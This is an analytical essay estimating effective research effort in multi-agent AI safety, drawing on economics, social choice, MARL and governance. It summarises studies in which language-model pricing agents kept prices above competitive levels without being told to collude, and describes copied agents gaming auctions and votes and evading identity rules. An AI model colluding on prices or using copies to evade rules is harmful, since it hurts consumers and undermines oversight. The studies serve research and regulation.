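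Respondents may also have favoured their own field. Most invitations went to people who had written papers that the survey's team had chosen as examples of each topic. The team asked everyone to rate only areas they knew, hoping that any such bias would be similar across topics and so raise all the scores without changing the ranking. Because responses were anonymous, nobody could check whether the bias was similar. The respondents who rated mechanism design evidently did not inflate its importance much, perhaps because they were more modest or came from another field. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, so few economists can have taken part.

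The summary of *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), places all multi-agent research areas in the top 30. This is true of the six topics in the survey's multi-agent category, but mechanism design and multi-agent communication ranked 64th. IAPS later cited the survey when it recommended four goals for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research, one of which was support for multi-agent systems. A government that relied on the summary would have little reason to notice that experts rated the economic side of the subject low.

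O'Brien and colleagues also describe a group of priorities that includes multi-agent test environments as "undercapitalized relative to risk". They may well be right, but this is their own judgement, because they did not ask respondents how much money these topics already received. The 2026 call could partly test the tractability ratings, because it offers up to the same $10 million, though it spreads the money over several topics.

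## How much adjacent research carries over

The widest realistic headcount gives multi-agent safety about 3,100 people, but it counts an auction theorist the same as someone who tests AI agents for collusion. A better count would give each person in an adjacent field a relevance weight, defined as their contribution to multi-principal safety as a fraction of a core researcher's. At a weight of 10%, ten such people contribute as much as one core researcher. Nobody has measured these weights. The best evidence is a handful of cases in which someone tested a result from an adjacent field on modern AI agents.

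### Economics: pricing agents

Economists have long studied how rival sellers can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists had programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price, at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price. Sceptics doubted this mattered in practice, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it.

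Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in much the same simulated market. Two agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and could leave notes for its next turn. In 42 runs, split between two versions of the instructions, prices typically settled above the competitive level. With the version that stressed profit, the sellers together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower with the other version, which included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The data are from late 2023 and early 2024, but Fish and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

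To look for the cause, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices. This fits an old explanation from economics, that sellers keep prices up because they expect rivals to punish a cut. In this case, a result, a market model and an explanation all carried over from earlier work.

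A less successful prediction from theory is that when sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest one gets every customer, competition in a single round will push the price down to about cost. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had seven standard learning algorithms play this game repeatedly, in all 28 pairings. Prices ended near cost in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried, and in five of the seven with it.

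Whether language models kept prices above cost depended on how the seller had connected them to the market. Agents that set one price every period, after reading the full recent history with the rival's prices, kept prices well above cost when they played against agents of the same kind. Agents that chose a range of prices every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved their prices towards cost.

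The theory of repeated games allows both outcomes. As Bichler and colleagues point out, it describes which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a particular group of learners will reach. A theorem can therefore hold for AI agents and still do little to help a regulator who wants to know whether prices will rise.

### Economics: a test of four ways to get cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several classical predictions by giving six language models four social dilemmas, games where everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Each model had to maximise its own points and faced every combination of the others, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

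Without help, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time, as theory predicts for selfish players. One of the games was a version of the trust game, in which one player can send money that grows on the way and the other can send some back. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) reports that people generally send money in both roles, so in this respect standard game theory described the AI agents better than it describes people.

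Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism, one of them in two versions. In the table, universal defection scores 0% and universal cooperation scores 100%.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation, full version | Partners change, and players see a partner's record and the records of its past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, simple version | Partners change, and players see only a partner's own record | 32% |
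| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember past rounds | 59% |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them, under rules they know in advance | 70% |
| Contracts | Players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that perfectly selfish players could sustain full cooperation under repetition, full reputation, mediation or contracts. In the experiment's repeated games, for example, there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate get 2 points each per round, so each expects 10 points. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, a player who defects from the start expects 3 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the remaining four, for a total of 7, so even a selfish player does better by cooperating.

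The theory gives the same guarantee for all four mechanisms, but the scores ranged from 23% to 80%. This spread is consistent with the theorem, because universal defection is also an equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) under every mechanism. The theorem alone, however, gives no reason to prefer contracts to reputation. The theory also predicts that cooperation is harder when future rounds are less likely, but in the reputation games a lower chance of another round went with more cooperation.

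Theory predicted outcomes better once the population could change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned more, and the average score rose to 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts. Classical results may therefore be a better guide to a market that has had time to adjust than to the first agents that companies release. However, stronger models have come out since this experiment, and they might play differently.

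Credit for this experiment is hard to divide. The ideas behind the proofs were already in the literature, and the case for contracts goes back to Ronald Coase's work in 1960. But Conitzer and others already included in the core count helped turn these ideas into a test for language models, which made the theorems much more useful.

### Economics: agents that can be copied, inspected and simulated

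Most economics assumes that players are separate individuals who cannot directly observe each other's thinking. Conitzer and Oesterheld examine what happens when the players are software and this assumption fails.

Copying can defeat a well-designed auction. Suppose an auctioneer sells two chips. Anna will pay 10 for the pair and nothing for just one, while Ben values each at 6. A standard extension of Vickrey's auction gives the chips to whoever values them most and charges each winner the loss they cause the other bidders. Ben wins both chips, since 12 is more than 10, and pays 10, because Anna would otherwise have won the pair, which is worth 10 to her.

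If Ben sends two agents under different names and each bids 6 for one chip, they still win. Had either agent stayed away, Anna would have won the pair and gained 10, while the other agent would have lost a chip worth 6. Each agent therefore causes the others a net loss of 4 and pays 4, so Ben pays 8 in total instead of 10. More than twenty years ago, Makoto Yokoo and other computer scientists described this problem, which they call false-name bidding. Vickrey's original auction avoids it when only one chip is for sale, because a second bid from Ben could only raise his price.

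Copies also complicate the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual analysis, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. But an agent facing a near-copy of itself has reason to think they will make the same choice. With the payoffs above, if the chance of a match is *p*, a cooperator expects 2*p* points and a defector expects *p* + 3(1 − *p*). Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 75%. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since its choice does not cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld found little guidance in that debate on how to build an agent that reasons this way.

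Agents that can inspect each other have more ways to cooperate. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before acting. One simple program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching, but changing a single line of code in one copy would end the cooperation. The general theorem for such games relies on equilibria that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls "very brittle".

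A more robust program cooperates 1% of the time without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs keep simulating each other until one happens to cooperate without looking, and then both cooperate. A player who switches to constant defection averages 1.02 points instead of 2.

In practice, reading code has worked less well. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma with access to each other's code. By its account, analysing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have reopened the question because they can read and write programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted programs that examined their opponent's code and adapted to it.

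In the trust game, a player who could simulate its partner would send money only if the simulated partner returned some. A partner who receives money can't tell whether it is in the simulation or the real game. It might know that there was a 50% chance of one simulation before the real game. Philosophers disagree over whether it should then put the chance that nobody simulates it at a half or a third, and its best choice may depend on the answer.

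Game theorists were studying program games long before language models could play them. Moshe Tennenholtz published the basic account in 2004. But most of their work is about people and firms, and program games are a small part of it.

### Social choice: disagreeing people, changing voters

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a single score to each answer, as if everyone had the same taste. In 2024, Conitzer and several colleagues proposed using social choice theory to handle people's disagreements.

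No set of scores can match the flatmates' circular majorities over heating plans, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and his result applies without change when voters rate a chatbot's answers.

Social choice theorists usually start with a fixed list of options and a fixed set of voters, but an AI system can write new options at any time. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, the agents wrote the mediation rules and contracts themselves, then chose one by approval voting, in which each voter approves as many options as it likes. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval in 70 to 90% of votes. A simple voting rule therefore worked well enough even though the options did not exist when the game began.

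A changing set of voters is a harder problem. An agent that would lose a vote by two to one can win by three to two if it can enter two copies of itself. In 2008, Conitzer worked out which voting rules that treat all options alike give voters no reason to vote more than once or to stay away. With two options, the best such rule picks the one that everybody prefers and tosses a coin if voters disagree. That would be useless for most decisions, so voting among agents will probably need a reliable way to tell which agents belong to the same principal.

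### MARL: learning curves and language models

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have known since the 1990s that systems that learn separately in a one-round dilemma tend to end up defecting. The language models in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues also defected, but the causes may differ because these models were not learning from repeated play when they chose.

Methods seem to carry over more easily than trained agents. Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners, and Tewolde and colleagues did something similar by trying every combination of their models. This revealed weaknesses that testing each model against copies of itself could have missed. For example, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model struggled to delegate consistently to the mediator the players had chosen, which lowered the average score for mediation.

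Reinforcement learning agents do not carry over easily, because researchers normally have to build each one for a particular environment. Tewolde and colleagues observe that it is hard to define what "the same" agent would be under another mechanism. A language model can read the new rules, so they could compare its behaviour across all the mechanisms.

The two kinds of agent also adapt at very different speeds. When Bichler and colleagues paired algorithms that learn only from their own results, prices in the typical market took about 600,000 periods to settle near cost, and some took up to 10 million. Fish and colleagues saw high prices within 300 periods. Even a correct MARL result about the behavior agents eventually settle into may therefore have little bearing on the first few hundred decisions of a pretrained agent.

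Memory and tools further distinguish deployed agents from agents in simple simulated worlds. In the pricing experiments, the format of an agent's history affected whether prices stayed high. A deployed agent might also search the web, run code and consult notes from last month, which agents in simple simulations don't do. These differences are probably why Schmidt Sciences asks for test environments with realistic tools and memory and won't fund work that uses only toy games.

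### AI governance: old rules and missing tools

Competition authorities have long worried that sharing commercial data makes it easier for rivals to collude. The same concern seems to apply to AI agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents with similar information and patience raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was only 7% when some agents had better data than others, and 10% when they differed in patience. Keppo and colleagues conclude that authorities could restrict data sharing.

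Their other suggestion, that policy should promote a variety of pricing algorithms, needs more care. Setting language models against Q-learning programs broke up collusion, but mixing larger and smaller language models did not. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing vendors did not in itself reduce collusion either, in a market with cheap models from four companies. A rule that only required sellers to buy from different AI companies might therefore not reduce collusion.

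Inspecting an agent's instructions is not enough either. Fish and colleagues changed prices considerably with wording that would look harmless to an inspector. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must also cover how the seller deployed the model.

Other governance proposals depend on tools that do not exist yet. In 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared technical systems for tracing an agent's actions to someone responsible, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and repairing harm. Number plates help trace cars to someone responsible, but a driver can't copy a car or merge it with another one. One research problem listed by Schmidt Sciences is how to update and revoke an agent's identity when people can copy, modify or merge the agent. Without a solution, people could easily evade a law that requires every agent to carry an identity.

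There may not be much time to influence the protocols that agents use. Schmidt Sciences says that new ones such as A2A, a standard for messages between agents, tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security. As such a standard spreads, it becomes more attractive to new users and harder to replace. A governance researcher who works with engineers on these protocols now may therefore contribute much more than one who drafts rules for tools that nobody is building.

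### Leech's model of academic work

In 2020 Gavin Leech, whose estimate of academic research Hilton later used, tried to estimate how much academics contribute to AI safety as a whole. People often argued for working on safety because so few others did, and Leech suspected they had overlooked many academics whose work helped with the problem but wasn't called AI safety.

He began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated what fraction of their work was relevant:

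relevant fraction = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *CS* is the part of *C* that also makes present systems safer. *S* is the share that aims directly at the safety of present systems, and *SL* is the part of *S* that will also help with much more advanced AI. Leech assumed that a unit of relevant academic work was worth 80% less than a unit of dedicated safety work.

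With made-up inputs of 90% for *C*, 10% for *CS*, 2% for *S* and 20% for *SL*, the relevant fraction is 2.2%. In a pool of 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to about 2,000 people. After the 80% discount, they contribute as much as about 400 dedicated researchers. The average academic in the pool counts for only 0.44% of a dedicated researcher, but the pool is so large that the total is still substantial.

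Leech concluded that academics' contribution to AI safety was at least the same order of magnitude as that of dedicated researchers, among whom he counted the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. His estimate was cautious in that it left out industry, other academic disciplines and the best-known academic safety groups. He described its range as vast and was confident only that the academic contribution was notable.

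Leech's critics mostly accepted that some academic work helps, but thought he had overestimated how much. One estimated that dedicated researchers do about 70% of the work by value. If there were 100 dedicated researchers alongside the 2,000 academics in the example, the academics together would contribute as much as 43 dedicated researchers. Each academic would then contribute about 2% as much as a dedicated researcher, a tenth of what Leech assumed.

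The critics argued that the core problems need people who are trying to solve them. One gave the example of formal methods, techniques for proving that a program meets a precise specification. Nobody can yet write a precise specification of "does not manipulate people", so better proof techniques would be of little use until safety researchers had produced one. Another critic thought that working on a relevant topic without the risk in mind could lose anywhere from 10% to 98% of the value.

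Leech later wrote that he thought his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound. He had also expected academia to do more safety work over time, and the paper counts support this, since most recent safety papers come from outside the safety organisations. However, the counts cover papers on safety itself, so they do not measure how much work not labelled as safety contributes.

The critics' argument is probably weaker for multi-principal safety than for the alignment of a single system, because game theorists and social choice theorists do study parties with different aims, even if they seldom have AI agents in mind. Yet false-name bidding and the problem of agent identity show that solutions designed for people can easily fail for software.

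### A range of weights for each field

An adjacent field's weight is the relevant share of its work multiplied by the value of that work per person, relative to core research. A range of 5 to 50% seems defensible for the value per person. It includes Leech's 20%, though even its lower end is above the 2% in the example. The relevant shares in this table are judgements based on the cases above. The middle guesses use 20% for value and a share near the middle of each range.

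| Field | Relevant share of its work | Weight (range) | Weight (middle guess) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARL | 5–20% | 0.3–10% | 2% | Many projects give all agents one goal or use simple simulated worlds |
| Social choice | 15–40% | 0.8–20% | 5% | Disagreement is its subject, but voters and options are usually fixed |
| Game theory and economic design | 3–15% | 0.2–8% | 1.5% | General theorems carry over, but most authors study people and firms |
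| AI governance | 10–30% | 0.5–15% | 4% | Many rules could apply to agents, but some need missing technical tools |

With the middle guesses and the earlier headcounts, the four fields together contribute about as much as 70 core researchers. The low ends give about 10 and the high ends about 330. The same assumption about value per person applies to every field, so if it is wrong for one, it is probably wrong in the same direction for the rest. This makes the low and high totals less extreme than they may seem.

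The basis for these ranges is very weak. People write about results that carried over but rarely about those they tried and abandoned, so a collection of cases cannot show what fraction of research is useful. Many of the successes, such as Coase's argument, are also old, but the weight given to present researchers should reflect what this year's research will add.

Even the ranking of the fields by helpfulness is uncertain. Critch and the commenter who rescored his table both rated social choice at least three times as helpful as MARL, but social choice theory had much less clear support in the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues. For a better estimate, core researchers would need to judge how much each paper in a random sample would help them, with perhaps a hundred recent papers from each field.

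### Why a field's average misleads about its best people

A field can have a low average weight even if a few of its researchers are highly relevant. In a hypothetical field of 300 social choice theorists, ten work full-time on AI agents with several principals and have a weight of 100%. Another 30 study related problems, such as voting under false names, and have a weight of 20%. The other 260 have a weight of 1%. Together they contribute the equivalent of 18.6 core researchers, so the average weight is about 6%.

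If a careful core count already includes the ten specialists, keeping the 6% weight would count them twice, so the weight should apply only to the other 290 people in the field. Those 290 contribute as much as 8.6 core researchers, an average weight of only 3%. A more complete core count therefore lowers the right weight for the rest of the field, even though nobody's work has changed.

Neither average is much use for a decision about one person. A funder who applied the 3% figure to a proposal from one of the 30 theorists who study false names would undervalue their work almost sevenfold.

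## Models of the marginal researcher's value

A relevance weight counts an adjacent researcher as a fraction of a core researcher, but it doesn't measure how much good one more core researcher would do. That depends on how the value of a field's work rises with the effort put into it. Nobody has measured this relationship for multi-agent safety, so the calculations here use a hypothetical problem with 10 core researchers and 1,000 adjacent ones, numbers similar to the real counts for the core and MARL.

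### The three-factor formula

Importance, tractability and neglectedness combine into one formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability:

good done / extra researcher = (good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra researcher)

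When the three fractions are multiplied, the percentage of the problem solved cancels because it is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second. The percentage increase in effort cancels between the second and third in the same way, leaving the good done per extra researcher.

Suppose that solving the problem would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each 1% solved, and that each 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of the problem. A researcher who joins a field of 10 increases effort by 10%, and so does 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10 units of good. In a field of 1,010, the same researcher increases effort by about 0.1% and does about 0.1 units of good.

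The formula is true by definition, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, so no prediction follows from it alone. The example gave a prediction only because it assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that a 1% increase in effort solves the same share of the problem in a field of 10 as in a field of 1,010.

### Logarithmic returns

Let *E* be the effort and *k* a constant that combines importance and tractability. Then:

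value = *k* ln *E*

value of one more unit of effort = *k* / *E*

Each doubling of effort adds the same value, about 0.69*k*, where *k* is 100 units in the example above. *Concave and convex altruism* derives the same result and warns that the result's elegance can make the assumption look mathematically necessary.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) made the main case for the assumption in *The law of logarithmic returns*, written while he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His argument starts with a single problem that researchers will solve once their total effort passes an unknown threshold. The threshold might be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. That range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling has about a 10% chance of solving the problem, judged from the outset. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years is as likely to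 succeed as going from 5,000 to 10,000, so each researcher-year in the early doubling is worth 500 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a whole research field by assuming that the difficulties of its problems span several orders of magnitude and have little to do with their benefits. If a field has about as many problems that take 100 researcher-years as problems that take 10, solving the harder ones takes ten times as much work and yields about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort then produces a similar amount of progress.

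Doubling the effort in a field roughly halves the marginal value of further work, whether researchers start with the easiest problems or with those that offer the most benefit for the effort. If they work on everything at once, returns can fall more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simple models, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut marginal value by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 such problems, the factor was 1.9.

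The data fit the law loosely. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt grants that running out of easy problems may not fully explain it. These are large, mature areas, and he expects the law to fail at the very start of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

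### One field, three answers

For the invented field, the logarithmic formula gives these values:

| Who counts | Effective effort (*E*) | Value of one more core researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Core researchers only | 10 | 0.1*k* |
| Everyone equally | 1,010 | About 0.001*k* |
| Adjacent researchers at a weight of 0.05 | 10 + (1,000 × 0.05) = 60 | About 0.017*k* |

A weight of 0.05 lies within the defensible range for all four adjacent fields. (The formula *k*/*E* is exact only for very small additions. An eleventh researcher really adds *k* ln(11/10), or 0.095*k*, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

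The first two answers differ by a factor of 101, which is enough to reverse a decision. On 80,000 Hours' scale, two points represent a factor of ten, so widening the border from 10 people to 1,010 lowers the problem's neglectedness score by four points. That is the gap at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the problems people seriously consider seldom differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. If so, a carelessly drawn border can cause as large an error as mistaking one of the easiest problems for one of the hardest.

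The factor of 101 depends on logarithmic returns. If the core behaves like Wagner-Döbler's new fields, marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of effort, and the gap shrinks to a factor of ten. The gap could be even smaller if returns fall as slowly as in a 2021 model by the funder Open Philanthropy. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, that model made the marginal value of donations through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, inversely proportional to effort to the power of 0.375. Donations to health charities are a poor guide to research, and Open Philanthropy's default for its grantmaking is logarithmic, but the figure gives some idea of how slowly returns can fall.

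| Marginal value falls in proportion to | Core-only answer divided by the equal-count answer | Core-only answer divided by the answer at weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (logarithmic returns) | 101 | 6 |
| The square root of effort | 10 | 2.4 |
| Effort to the power of 0.375 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

### Matching the count to the problem

So far *k* has stayed the same while the count changed. That is right when the question is how much effort reaches one fixed problem, in which case the count should weight adjacent researchers. But someone who draws a wider border often has a wider problem in mind, such as all harmful conflict among people, firms and machines. That problem has its own constant, *K*. If the wider border raises the headcount from 10 to 1,010, one more researcher on the wider problem is worth *K*/1,010. This equals the core-only answer, *k*/10, only if *K* is 101 times *k*, which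 with equal tractability means that solving the wider problem would do 101 times as much good.

The wider problem may not be worth enough more than the core to offset its larger number of researchers. If it is worth only 20 times as much, a researcher there adds about 0.02*k*, and one in the core can do five times as much good. 80,000 Hours notes that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones for this reason. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it.

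*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post on back-of-the-envelope calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, warns about estimates that use a wide version of the problem for importance and a narrow one for investment. In multi-agent safety, such an estimate might assume that AI agents will soon run much of the economy, that their conflicts could be catastrophic, and that only about ten people work on the problem. But the catastrophe belongs to the wide problem, which regulators, economists and security engineers also reduce. If the wide problem is worth 101*k*, dividing that value by 10 people gives 10.1*k* per researcher, which is 101 times the correct figure.

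People who think the field is crowded can make the opposite mistake by counting every game theorist but crediting the work only with preventing collusion among AI agents. The resulting estimate, *k*/1,010, is 101 times too low if the game theorists contribute nothing to that problem.

Both mistakes are easy to make because the two numbers usually come from different sources. Descriptions of a risk tend to cover everything that could go wrong, regardless of who might prevent it, while headcounts are based on the labels that researchers or their employers use. Checking each number separately may not reveal the mismatch, since both may be accurate.

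80,000 Hours keeps the numbers consistent in another way. It usually counts only direct effort (work by people who are trying to solve the problem) and lowers the solvability score if much of the progress comes from elsewhere. In the invented field, a 1% increase in direct effort is a tenth of a researcher. With adjacent work weighted at 0.05, that raises effective effort from 60 to 60.1, or by a sixth of 1%, so solvability is a sixth of what it would be if the core worked alone. Multiplying the core-only answer of *k*/10 by a sixth gives *k*/60, the same as the weighted count. An estimate that both lowers solvability and uses the weighted count penalises the field twice for the same adjacent work.

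### Substitutes and complements

The weighted sum treats adjacent researchers as substitutes for core ones. At a weight of 0.05, twenty adjacent researchers can always replace one core researcher, even the last one. This is implausible in a field where core researchers test AI agents and adjacent researchers prove theorems, because no number of theorems will show how a particular model behaves.

Economists have a standard formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, that covers both possibilities. If *C* is the number of core researchers and *A* the number of adjacent ones, effective effort is:

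*E* = (*a* × *C*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *A*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

The share *a* sets how much the core matters relative to adjacent fields, and the exponent *r* sets how easily one can replace the other. When *r* is 1, the formula is a weighted sum and the two are perfect substitutes. As *r* falls, replacement gets harder. With logarithmic returns, the two become complements when *r* drops below zero, so each extra adjacent researcher makes core researchers more valuable.

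With equal shares (*a* = 0.5) and an exponent of −1, effective effort is 2*CA* / (*C* + *A*), which comes to 19.8 for the invented field. One more core researcher is then worth:

*k* × (1/*C*²) / (1/*C* + 1/*A*) = *k* × 0.01 / 0.101 ≈ 0.099*k*

This is close to the core-only answer of 0.1*k*, although the formula includes all 1,000 neighbours. The table shows how the result changes with the exponent when the shares are kept equal.

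| Exponent *r* | Value of one more core researcher | Value of one more adjacent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 0.001*k* | 0.001*k* |
| 0.5 | 0.009*k* | 0.0009*k* |
| 0 (the limit as *r* approaches zero) | 0.05*k* | 0.0005*k* |
| −1 (complements) | 0.099*k* | 0.00001*k* |

Wide counts therefore matter when adjacent work substitutes for core work. When adjacent work complements core work, narrow counts are nearly right and the shares make little difference. Even if the core's share were only 5%, an exponent of −1 would give 0.084*k*.

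But narrow counts work for complements only while adjacent researchers are plentiful. Suppose the core needs a reliable way to identify agents that people can copy, and only five adjacent researchers know how to build one. With 10 core researchers, 5 adjacent ones and the same exponent, a sixth adjacent researcher is worth about 0.13*k* and an eleventh core researcher about 0.03*k*. A total of 15 would not show the shortage. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* similarly argues that a field with plenty of money and little talent is not "somewhat neglected", because it needs talent much more than money.

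Results carried across fields include both substitutes for core research and complements to it. Condorcet's cycles and Vickrey's auction are substitutes, because they spared core researchers some work they would otherwise have done. The experiments on pricing agents and on ways to get cooperation look more like complements, because theory and experiment each made the other more informative. Most team-based MARL may be neither, since it does little to replace core work or make it more informative.

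Someone who gives even odds to the weighted sum (0.017*k*) and the complements formula (0.099*k*) should expect one more core researcher to be worth about 0.058*k*, more than three times the value under the weighted sum alone. The case for hiring into the core can therefore hold despite considerable doubt about whether neighbouring work is a complement, provided that *k* is the same in both models.

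### A newcomer, a mover and a translator

A newcomer from outside all these fields adds one core researcher after training. A MARL or mechanism-design researcher who moves into the core also adds one, but the adjacent field loses a person. The equal count stays at 1,010 after such a move, so it misses any extra value of working in the core. The core-only count rises by one, but it wrongly gives no value to the work the researcher gave up.

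For a fuller comparison, suppose the field stays the same size for ten years. Suppose also that the newcomer needs two years of training and the mover one, and that neither produces anything useful while training. Both assumptions about training are guesses. The newcomer then contributes 8 researcher-years to the core. The mover contributes 9 but gives up ten years of adjacent work, which at a weight of 0.05 is worth half a core researcher-year, for a net gain of 8.5.

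| Ten-year value, after retraining and adjacent work given up | Core only | Everyone equally | Weight of 0.05 | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.80*k* | 0.008*k* | 0.13*k* | 0.79*k* |
| Mover | 0.90*k* | −0.001*k* | 0.14*k* | 0.89*k* |

The negative figure is the year lost to retraining, which is the move's only effect under the equal count. Where the move is worthwhile, the mover does slightly better than the newcomer, only because the mover's training is shorter.

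*k* also leaves out the value of what both people give up. A mechanism designer who stops improving kidney exchanges leaves patients worse off. If ten years of that work were worth 0.2*k*, the move would be a mistake under the weighted count and a good decision under the complements formula. If a newcomer leaves a job in medicine, the value of that work has to be subtracted too. Trainees also take up core researchers' time, which is scarce in a field of ten.

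If the weighted model uses a researcher's own weight *w* instead of the field's average, that researcher's move adds a net 9 − 10*w* researcher-years over ten years. A theorist who studies voting under false names and has a weight of 0.2 would add 7, less than the newcomer. Someone with a weight above 0.9 already does nearly full core work under another label, so moving would produce a net loss. Researchers in neighbouring fields whose work is most relevant therefore add the least by moving, unless their expertise would also make them better than the average core researcher.

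These calculations assume that nobody else reacts when a researcher changes fields. If the core has a fixed number of posts, a newcomer who takes one displaces the next-best applicant and adds only the difference between their contributions. If the mover's old department hires a replacement, the adjacent field loses little. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, makes a similar assumption about money and thinks it could fail because early work can either attract other funders or give them less reason to contribute.

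A translator, who carries problems and results between fields, changes the weights rather than the headcounts. Simple counts can't capture this because the core-only count fixes every neighbour's weight at zero and the equal count fixes it at one. In the weighted model, raising the average weight of 1,000 people from 0.05 to 0.051 adds as much effective effort as one more core researcher. Reaching a thousand people is unrealistic, but raising 20 people from 0.05 to 0.10 would have the same effect. A test environment that lets auction theorists try their rules on language models could plausibly do that.

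If core and neighbouring work are complements, making the 1,000 neighbours 2% more useful would add only about 0.0002*k* a year, because their work is already plentiful. A translator would do more good by bringing known results to the ten core researchers. Making each of them 10% more productive, perhaps by saving them from proving theorems that economists proved decades ago, would add as much as an eleventh colleague. A core researcher who becomes a translator also gives up their own research output, so for that person these figures are the break-even points.

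### Very small fields

In a very small field, the return on each added researcher could rise before it falls. Donny Feng argues that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, and gives solar energy as an example. Investment in renewables, mostly solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Someone estimating neglect would dismiss such a field as crowded.

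Solar deployment is a weak comparison for research because it consists largely of making and installing the same product many times. Start-up costs are more relevant. If maintaining a shared test environment takes five full-time people, a field of four produces nothing useful. A field of ten has five people left for research, and an eleventh person increases that number by 20%, so the newcomer is worth about 0.2*k* instead of 0.1*k*. The simple formula therefore underestimates a newcomer's value once the field is past the threshold. Below the threshold, it greatly overestimates the value of a single hire, though a funder could still get the field past that point by hiring several people at once.

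80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because the first people to study a problem also learn whether it deserves more attention. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. Researchers in neighbouring fields may also have done some of the start-up work already, for example by building MARL simulations that core researchers can adapt.

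A commenter on the tractability post describes logarithmic returns as an "ignorance prior" that anyone who knows a problem's structure should abandon. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have delivered COVID vaccines to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Some multi-agent problems have a similar threshold. For example, if secure communication between agents works only when every major developer adopts it, an estimate should model adoption directly. Most of the open questions are vaguer than that, and their structure is unknown.

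### Neglect for a good reason

A field may be small because people correctly judged that it has less to offer. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* observes that diminishing returns make neglect a strong guide if others allocate resources at random, but that most funders do not. In the extreme case, everyone joins the field where they would add most until *k*/*E* is the same everywhere. A field with a hundredth as many people as another would then have a hundredth of the other's *k*, and its small size would be no reason to join it.

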